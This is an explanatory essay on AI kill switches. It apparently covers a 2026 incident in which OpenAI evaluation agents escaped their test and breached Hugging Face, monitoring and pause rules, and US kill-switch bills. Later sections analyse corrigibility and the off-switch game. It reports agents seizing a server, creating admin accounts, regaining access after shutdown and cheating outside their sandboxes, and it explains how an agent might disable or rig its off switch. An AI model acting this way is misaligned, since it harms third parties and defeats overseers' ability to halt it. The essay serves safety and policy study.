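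In the five and a half hours between the alert and when responders began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a server at OpenAI and created an administrator account.

Stopping every copy of the research model took much longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, but OpenAI found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A kill switch halts only the copies its operator knows about. It also does not remove what the agents have made. Responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts, and some agents active on 19 July had regained access using material left by earlier ones. Knight Capital similarly still held unwanted shares after its router stopped.

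### A pause unless the alert is false

OpenAI has since extended what it calls chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an AI system checks an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of danger. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour. The staff may end the run immediately, and OpenAI expects them to pause it unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

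On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they could do so only if they showed that the alert was wrong. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt all evaluations of a given type at once, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI repeated its eventual aim of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" in a 2 September reply to 31 members of Congress, quoted in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026). Greg Casar, one of the two representatives who led the inquiry, called the company's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning". Other members had already introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible.

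Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, in which agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

As Goryachev points out, the 30 minutes are for checking the alert, and OpenAI has not said how long the whole process takes from alert to halt. OpenAI separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an hour would pass before anyone began to stop the agents.

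### What agents could do in half an hour

Suppose that 1,200 agents are running and each takes one action every ten seconds. The number of agents comes from the incident, but the action rate is an assumption. Each agent takes 180 actions in 30 minutes, so together they take:

1,200 × 180 = 216,000 actions

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, because a model may reason for a long time between actions. The 1,200 agents were also not all active at once. METR counted 533 on the message board while the attack was building up.

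| Rate of action | In 30 minutes | In 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 agents, one action every ten seconds | 216,000 | 432,000 |
| 1,200 agents, one action a minute | 36,000 | 72,000 |
| 533 agents, one action a minute | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Average of the actions Hugging Face recovered from the busiest day | 160 | 320 |

The last row uses the figure of 7,677 actions for 11 July from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That figure certainly undercounts what the agents did, because *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* covers only the roughly 17,600 actions investigators could reconstruct and leaves out most of what the agents did elsewhere. The true rate was probably between the extremes, which are more than a thousandfold apart.

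Counting actions is also a poor way to measure harm, because most of an agent's actions achieve nothing, while a single one can expose a company's passwords. The times in OpenAI's report test the 30-minute rule better. If staff had received an alert the moment Hugging Face's server disclosed its data, and had taken the full 30 minutes, the agents would have shared the credentials four minutes before the deadline.

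### An alert a day earlier

OpenAI has a good reply to this. It says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. With 24 hours' notice, staff could spend 30 minutes checking the alert and still have 23 and a half hours left to stop the agents. Even at the highest assumed rate, the 216,000 actions would all have come before the break-in. An early alert, like a larger separation distance around a robot, gives a slow stop time to take effect.

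If the claim is right, a pause that depends on people would have been fast enough in July. But OpenAI made the claim about an incident it had already studied, and it used hindsight to improve the monitor with which it reviewed the transcripts. Uber's simulation of its own crash had the same weakness. METR did not check OpenAI's claim.

The next incident may also give less warning. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results may not carry over to OpenAI's monitor or to agents that are merely trying to cheat. Still, if a monitor misses an attack, it doesn't matter whether staff have 30 minutes or 30 seconds to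 respond.

An early alert also does not guarantee an early stop. The break-in happened even though an alert had come two weeks before it, on 27 June. The new rule should make a repeat less likely, provided that false alarms are rare enough that people keep taking the pages seriously.

Staff could also shorten the delay by pausing the agents first and using the 30 minutes to decide whether to restart them. Pausing an internal test mostly wastes computing time and delays research, whereas halting Knight's router would have disrupted share trading across the country. Frequent interruptions to a large training run could become expensive, and staff might start looking for ways around them. But in a cybersecurity evaluation with some safeguards switched off, there seems to be little reason to keep the agents running while people check.

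### When a correct command comes too late

Shortly before the break-in, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) had identified this kind of delay as a hazard. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they studied an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They based its safeguards on public documents and applied three methods from other safety-critical industries.

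The first method, STECA, checks whether a planned system of control is complete. For each control, an analyst identifies who is responsible, what that person can do and what information they receive. The researchers found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. One was a 30-minute delay in monitoring, which they compared with the speed at which agents act. This figure predates OpenAI's 30-minute window for checking an alert, but it raises the same difficulty. The researchers also found that the public documents described a power to pause or restrict an AI system without naming anyone who held it.

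In STPA, the second method, analysts take each command that a controller can give and work out when it would be unsafe. One unsafe case is a command to kill an agent that arrives after the agent has produced harmful output. This can happen even if every part works as designed, because the information reached the controller late or because the organisation's procedure for deciding took too long after the controller recognised the danger. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came late, at least for Hugging Face, and a 30-minute check could make the decision too slow.

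FRAM, the third method, is used to look for harm that builds up through ordinary variation in people's work. A team might drop monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, or grant one more exception to a restriction. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they gradually weaken the safeguards. OpenAI's pause could become less effective in this way if the number of agents grows faster than the number of people who answer the pages.

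The analysis has no data on how any real company works, and Carlucci and colleagues do not estimate how likely each hazard is. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls, which is doubtful for agents that cheat. Their definition of loss of control may be the most useful part for judging kill switches. People have lost control if they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. By that definition, a kill switch that works too slowly to prevent the harm does not count as control.

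### Where OpenAI's changes would rank

OpenAI's changes would hold different ranks if machinery law applied to them.

| Change | Closest equivalent in machinery | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible | Inherently safe design | First step |
| Restricting which networks and systems agents can reach | Guard | Second step, as safeguarding |
| Automatic shutdown for severe alerts (planned) | Protective stop | Second step, as safeguarding |
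| Pause after people have checked an alert | Emergency stop | Second step, as a complementary measure |

The 30-minute rule therefore ranks lowest of the four, even though an AI system raises the alert. The planned shutdown when nobody answers a page is closer to a hold-to-run control, because the agents could continue only while someone was paying attention.

An automatic shutdown would still be less dependable than a light curtain, because OpenAI's monitor has to classify an agent's behaviour as dangerous or safe, and it may do so quickly but wrongly. The barrier around the agents is also weaker than a steel fence around a machine, because agents can search for gaps. OpenAI had tested its barrier before the agents got past it. The company now puts two independent layers of network restrictions around high-risk work, on the assumption that either could fail. The same risk is a reason to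 keep the emergency stop.

The first step may offer the largest gain. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. In the stopping-delay formula, reducing the rate of harm a hundredfold has the same effect as cutting a 30-minute delay to 18 seconds. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measured how often the models misbehaved, not how much damage they did each time.

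OpenAI had deliberately left those protections out to test what its models could do at their most dangerous. Such a test is like maintenance with the guard open, which machinery law allows only if the machine moves slowly and under continuous human control. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days, and the agents allowed to reason longest were the most likely to join the message board. Fewer agents and shorter runs would have lowered the risk, but they might also have hidden what the models could do with several days to work, which was part of what OpenAI wanted to find out.

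## The US AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917. The bill would require large AI developers to keep a working kill switch and let the federal government order them to use it. It would not require safer design or guards. Its wording may also not cover the Hugging Face break-in, one of the two incidents its sponsors say it addresses.

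In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it doesn't pass by then, he will be better placed to try again, because Democrats will control the House from January and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

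A separate Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, has also stalled. Republican John Kennedy tried to pass it on the Senate floor on 16 September, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in a day, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

### Which companies and models it covers

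The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only to companies that operate such a system, offer it to third parties and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

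The revenue test could delay a company's duties for a new model. If a company releases a model in March 2027 and the regulator treats it as a separate system, the company's duties for it would not begin until January 2028, because the model earned nothing in 2026. The company may have replaced the model by then. The regulator could avoid this delay by treating all of a company's models as one system, which the text does not clearly rule out.

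The cost test could also shift as cloud prices change. If prices halved, computing power that cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and a model could drop below the threshold without being any less capable. The EU AI Act avoids this by counting arithmetic operations instead.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and then every year. The Secretary could use these updates to close both gaps.

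### What a developer must be able to do

The bill requires a covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce output;
- terminate users' access to the system;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky;
- shut the system down.

The text does not explain how the last of these differs from the first. It also sets no maximum time for a halt and does not expressly require a company to test its switch. Within 180 days, the Secretary must publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown. By comparison, machinery law requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible, and European trading rules require firms to test their shutdown arrangements every year.

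The bill also lists milder measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk, though the Secretary only has to "consider" requiring them. A company could slow the system down, give it less computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Some of these measures would help bring a service to a safe state, as the EU AI Act's stop procedure is supposed to do.

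The bill requires a federal order to be proportionate to the incident, but it does not require the Secretary to try a milder measure first. The sponsors describe this part of the bill more strongly than the text justifies. The press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), promises to "establish a graduated response framework". Lieu describes a shutdown as a last resort, after restrictions, in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026).

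### When the government may order a stop

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Outside testing, any of the following would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
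- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Subsection (c) would let the Secretary issue an order once a covered incident had occurred, even if the developer's own controls were still working or the developer had not yet tried them. Some summaries of the bill wrongly claim that the government may step in only after those controls have failed.

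The Secretary can act only after an incident, whereas a machine's emergency stop is also for "impending danger". The Secretary may still be able to act before anyone gets hurt, because sabotage, concealment and loss of control count as incidents. But evidence that a model could do great harm is not enough by itself. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation overstated the power when he praised the bill for letting the government act if a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

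In another respect, the trigger is very broad. Read literally, the bill's definition of loss of control would cover a customer-service system that pressed callers to buy upgrades when nobody had intended it to. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a system changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but does not limit the definition to them.

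Federal intervention could also be slow. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, 24 days after the agents first extracted data. The Secretary might learn of an incident sooner from the victim or the press, but the company could use its own switch at any time, so a federal order would usually be a backup to the company's own stop.

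### Penalties and appeals

A company that violates the law could pay up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the provisions on emergency orders. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so defying an order could cost it roughly 15 times that much each day.

The bill is more lenient about faulty switches than machinery law, which requires the emergency stop to be available and operational at all times. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill does not treat it as a violation. This gives companies a reason to look for defects, but it would also let a developer run a powerful model for weeks with a switch it knew to be faulty.

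Once the Secretary issues an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

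The text does not specify how an order ends or what a company must show before restarting its model. Under the rule for machines, releasing the emergency stop does not restart the machine. A similar rule for AI would let the government lift an order without implying that the model was safe to run.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would have counted

OpenAI said the break-in occurred "during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that this exclusion leaves out the scenarios that prompted the bill.

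The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". The agents had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still working on their test, and that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. The government seems to have the better argument. Developers need an exclusion so that they can provoke bad behaviour safely, and that reason no longer applies once agents attack another company. But the wording is unclear enough that a company could decide it need not report such an incident.

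The bill also covers only technology that is offered to third parties. Most of the attacking agents ran a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill could cover that model if the regulator treated all of OpenAI's models as one system, but would not if it treated each model separately.

The Secretary could fix this second problem by updating the definitions of covered companies and technology. The testing exclusion would be harder to change. Roll Call reports that CISA would also determine which incidents the bill covers, but under the bill's text, the annual update does not include the definition of those incidents, so Congress would probably have to amend that definition.

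Whoever drafted the exclusion almost certainly did not have this incident in mind, which may explain the mismatch. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part.

Even a bill that clearly covered the incident would have changed little, because OpenAI could already stop the test runs. Most of the delay came before its alert, and the bill does not require developers to monitor their models. A legal duty to maintain a full shutdown might have helped OpenAI find the last running version of its research model before 29 July.

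TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* likewise says that government shutdown powers in general work only if someone with the legal authority to act can recognise in real time that a model has crossed a threshold.

Another House proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, focuses on this earlier stage. It would have a federal standards agency develop standards for tracking agents, monitoring them in real time, and verifying who built and operates them, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). Such standards might have helped Hugging Face, which locked the agents out without knowing whose they were.

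### A stop with nothing to back up

Lieu compares AI kill switches with those in manufacturing plants. The comparison supports requiring a switch, but a European machine builder also has to make the machine as safe as possible and guard against the remaining hazards. Under H.R. 9917, a developer with a good switch could comply even if it trained the model carelessly and did not restrict what the model could access.

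A defender of the bill could reasonably reply that one law does not have to cover everything, just as a law on car brakes does not have to cover seat belts. Some states already have laws on AI oversight and transparency, so developers would have duties besides the switch.

ISO 13850 covers only emergency stops, but it bans using them in place of safeguarding. Congress could add a similar sentence to H.R. 9917, even though the bill is also narrow. The sentence would have less force than in machinery law, because no comparable federal law requires safer AI design. But it might stop a developer sued over an accident from arguing that it owed no safety measures beyond a compliant switch.

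Some of the bill's supporters also give a reason to worry about substitution. In the press release, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network predicts that companies able to switch off their agents will release products sooner and enter higher-stakes markets. Lieu likewise writes that brakes let cars go fast. Both are probably right about the incentive. But if a better switch halves the stopping delay and the company responds by running twice as many agents, expected harm under the stopping-delay formula stays the same.

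Lieu also argues that adequate guardrails will become harder to build as models get smarter. This is like the machinery manufacturer's defence that safer design is beyond the state of the art. It is a good reason to want a backup but a weaker reason to rely on one, because a model clever enough to get past a guardrail may also be clever enough to interfere with its shutdown. The bill provides for this by making such interference a covered incident.

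### The shutdown of two Anthropic models

The federal government had already caused a shutdown. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models.

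Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify security weaknesses and show how to exploit them. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein, the government claimed that the method enabled a cyber weapon. Anthropic called it a narrow weakness that regulators already knew about and that competing models shared.

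Rozenshtein complains that no independent technical standard or process existed for deciding whether Anthropic or the government was right. If Anthropic was right, the order cut off many harmless users while leaving the same weakness available elsewhere, but if the government was right, waiting for an actual attack could have been much worse. It was also unsettled whether remote access to a model counts as an export.

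The shutdown affected so many people because Anthropic could not single out the users the government wanted to exclude. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, but that helps only if the company knows which accounts to suspend. A selective stop therefore depends on decisions made long before the emergency, such as how the company identifies its customers.

The sponsors present their bill as a better tool for such cases, and in some ways it is, with defined triggers, a report to Congress and a quick appeal. But it probably would not have authorised the June order. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards is not a covered incident unless the Secretary reads "loss of control" broadly, and the testing exclusion may apply if researchers found it in a structured test. The bill's wording therefore does not closely fit either of the two incidents the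 sponsors use to argue for it.

### Who presents the switch as enough

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC, "It's not enough to have a kill switch," according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026). He is more immediately worried about people using AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, and a switch does little against this once the user has the information they need. Gates would rather have mandatory monitoring. He says that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and become impossible to shut down. In July, OpenAI's agents did take control of one of the company's servers, although the company could still stop them.

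Few of the bill's supporters dispute Gates's view that a switch is not enough. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, calls the bill "a great step in the right direction" but says more work is needed. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to pass an incident-reporting bill as well. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The sponsors come closest to presenting the switch as sufficient in their press release, which claims that the bill "addresses the problems" caused by the two incidents and any similar ones in future.

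The greater risk is that Congress passes only the kill switch requirement because it is easier to pass than the other measures. Lieu calls it a "common sense idea" that can pass before January, but the testing bill is still a draft. The press release cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, which makes the requirement attractive to pass first. Doing so would be harmless if the other measures followed, but Congress might then feel less pressure to act on AI again.

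Other critics worry that the wrong people could use a switch. The CyberScoop article compares it with the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the following year. The comparison is weak in one respect, because H.R. 9917 leaves the switch with the company and gives the government only the power to issue orders. A company that hosts its own model can also usually turn it off already.

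The article's argument about dependence is stronger. If banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, shutting them down could be dangerous, and foreign governments may avoid American AI that Washington can order offline. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but the emergency power refers only to proportionate action. The article proposes mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability instead. All of these could encourage safer design, so the article's position is closer to the machinery ranking than that of some of the bill's supporters, even though the article opposes the bill.

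Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it "dangerously unclear" who would use AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the official, the actions and the trigger. The trigger is the least satisfactory of the three, because "loss of control" could cover almost any unintended goal but might not cover a dangerous capability at all.

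### Proposals that go beyond a switch

California came close to requiring both a kill switch and other safeguards in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to maintain a kill switch, report on their safety testing and guarantee that they would not create models with hazardous capabilities, according to *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024). Legislators later softened the guarantee to a duty of reasonable care. The final version also required a written safety protocol and independent audits.

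That version defined a full shutdown to include stopping training and any covered model under the developer's control, so it would have applied to an unreleased model like the one OpenAI was testing in July. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Two years later, he signed an order to explore an AI kill switch, blaming federal inaction, according to AFP's *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

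An amendment proposed in the UK Parliament in 2026 would create a last-resort power to shut down AI systems. Calling the power a last resort implies that other measures should come first, but a shutdown power does not by itself require anyone to take them.

Three other US proposals would add evaluations of AI models. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes risk-management frameworks, continuing assessments, audits and incident reports, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. As introduced, the Act would also have barred states from imposing new duties in several of these areas. Trahan's November revision would keep stronger state laws.

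Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares that revision with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Means of stopping a model | Other main safety measures | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Developer's switch and federal order | Incident reports; milder measures for the Secretary to consider | In a House committee |
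| SB 1047 | Developer's full shutdown, including training | Reasonable care, safety protocol, testing and audits | Vetoed in 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Government power to block a model | Evaluations and audits, but no binding federal safety standards | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Government power to block a model | Evaluations and approval before release | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government power to block a model | Government evaluators inside companies, developer liability and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |

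A developer that needs approval has a reason to fix a dangerous model before releasing it, although an evaluation alone does not make a model safer. Limits on how fast capabilities grow would come closer to inherently safe design because they would restrict the hazard itself.

Approval before release would not have prevented the July break-in, since most of the agents ran a model that OpenAI was still testing internally. The SAFE AI draft looks better suited to that situation because it would put evaluators inside the company, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

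## The off-switch game: when a machine has reason to accept being stopped

An engineer who fits an emergency stop to a mechanical press has to worry about worn brakes and broken cables, but not about the press trying to avoid being stopped, since it has no goals. An AI agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to avoid being stopped, because it can usually achieve more of the goal by continuing to run.

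Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* illustrates the difference with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero has no information that people could shut it down and no means of preventing them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. A more powerful agent might disable its off switch, copy itself to another server or make threats, so whether it shuts down also depends on its own goals. Saying that an agent "wants" something need only mean that it behaves as if it does, so the argument does not require machines to have feelings.

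This is a real difference between AI and machinery, but it does not support relying on an AI kill switch. A worker who reaches the red button in time can at least expect the press to stop, while someone using an AI kill switch may not be able to expect the same.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible system must at least:

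- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Designers can reward an agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent, that people will press the button with probability 0.5, and that disabling the button reduces the agent's reward by 1. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent expects 5 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent does best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent has no reason to interfere either way only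 if shutdown is worth exactly 10.

Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, a way of keeping that balance automatically. The agent receives compensation for shutting down, equal to whatever it would expect if nobody pressed the button. This fails in two ways. The agent will not give up even a trivial amount of value to make sure that the systems it builds also obey the button. It may also rig the button. In one example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The compensation then rises to 10, so the agent expects 10 whichever way the coin lands.

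Later work suggests the difficulty is general. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of decision problems, no single reward function can make an agent meet all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button. It proposes several separate objectives instead, with the safety objectives always taking priority over the task.

### The three options

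*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence about what is best.

The robot is considering a single action. Its value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. The human knows U but cannot simply write it down for the robot, which has only a set of possible values and their probabilities. The robot has three options:

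1. It can act without asking, for instance by disabling the switch first. This is worth E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. If the human judges perfectly, this is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

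With a perfect judge, deferring is never worse than the other two options. It yields the larger of U and 0, which is never less than either one, so its average can't be less than 0 or the average of U. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Then:

- acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2;
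- switching off is worth 0;
- deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 on average by deferring, even though it estimates that the action is probably good, because the human prevents a loss of 10 in four cases out of ten.

The robot has a reason to leave the switch working only because the human's choice depends on U. If the switch were triggered at random, the robot would learn nothing about U from it.

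The third option also differs from an ordinary emergency stop because the robot waits for permission before it acts, as a machine with a hold-to-run control does, so there is no stopping delay. An agent that has already started would need a reason to stop partway, and an agent that asked before each of thousands of actions would be very slow. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work found the main results hold only if asking the human has no downside.

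### When the human makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so the robot should defer only while the human's error rate, e, is at most 0.4. If the human errs half the time, deferring is worth 1, and the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

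Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch. A machine that always obeys its off switch is therefore not always the safest one, and the designer has to decide whose commands the machine should obey.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general formula that allows the human to err at different rates on good and bad actions. The two kinds of mistake affect the robot differently. If the human's only mistake is failing to stop bad actions, the value of deferring in the example never falls below 2, which is what the robot gets by acting alone. Even a human who lets everything through therefore gives the robot no reason to disable the switch. But if the human's only mistake is stopping good actions,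 and the human stops more than two thirds of them, the robot does better by acting alone.

So a robot may accept a switch that protects nobody. Rafaela Vasquez failed to stop the car in Tempe, and a car designed along these lines would have left her brake pedal working and still hit Elaine Herzberg, because the game deals with a machine's resistance to being stopped rather than a person's inattention. The game also gives some reason for caution about stopping agents at the slightest doubt, although a pause that delays a good action does less harm than one that prevents it.

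### When the machine is certain

The robot becomes less willing to defer as its confidence grows. In the next table, the action is still worth either +10 or −10, but the probability that it is good varies.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which the robot should defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
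| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer only if the human is wrong no more often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge, and loses by deferring to anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

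A large possible loss can give even a confident robot reason to defer. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure of gaining 10, but the remaining 1 per cent is a loss of 500. Acting is worth 4.9 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, so the robot should defer if the human's error rate, e, is below about 34 per cent. This is encouraging for the most dangerous actions, provided that the robot recognises the danger and gives it a realistic probability.

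Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company under commercial pressure would therefore be tempted to build a less uncertain robot. In their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If it had another source, the robot might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

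### A machine with the wrong model

The robot in the game may be unsure about U, but it has a correct method for learning U from the human. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens if a programmer gets that method wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.

In one of Carey's examples, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value it has. There is a 10 per cent chance that a sign error in the machine's code makes it calculate the −50 as +54. A faulty machine always takes the risky action, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5 per cent of all cases this produces a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The machine gains at most 2 in the other cases, so people would be better off without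 it.

Adding an off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The faulty machine can infer from a shutdown order which of the two cases it is in, but it calculates that continuing is better in both. The order cannot correct the sign error because the machine is programmed to treat that part of its code as certainly correct.

Carey doubts that making the machine uncertain about its code as well is a practical way to solve this problem. The machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and reasoning over all those possibilities would take far too much computation. Soares and colleagues had earlier raised a similar worry that a machine told to maximise human satisfaction might be unsure which drugs satisfy people most, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

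Carey also considers a machine whose code forces it to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it takes the risky one. This earns 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the machine works and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the point at which the command takes effect, a faulty machine does so and the large losses return.

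In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two more reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning what people prefer, or it might value this but not be certain of learning their actual preferences.

### A machine that knows more than the human

Garber and colleagues show that a machine can have a reason to bypass the switch when it and the human each know something the other does not, even if they share the same goal and the human is perfectly rational.

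In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files from a person's computer. The code suits either an old (legacy) or a modern operating system, and only the assistant knows which. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0, the old system, or version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
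|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

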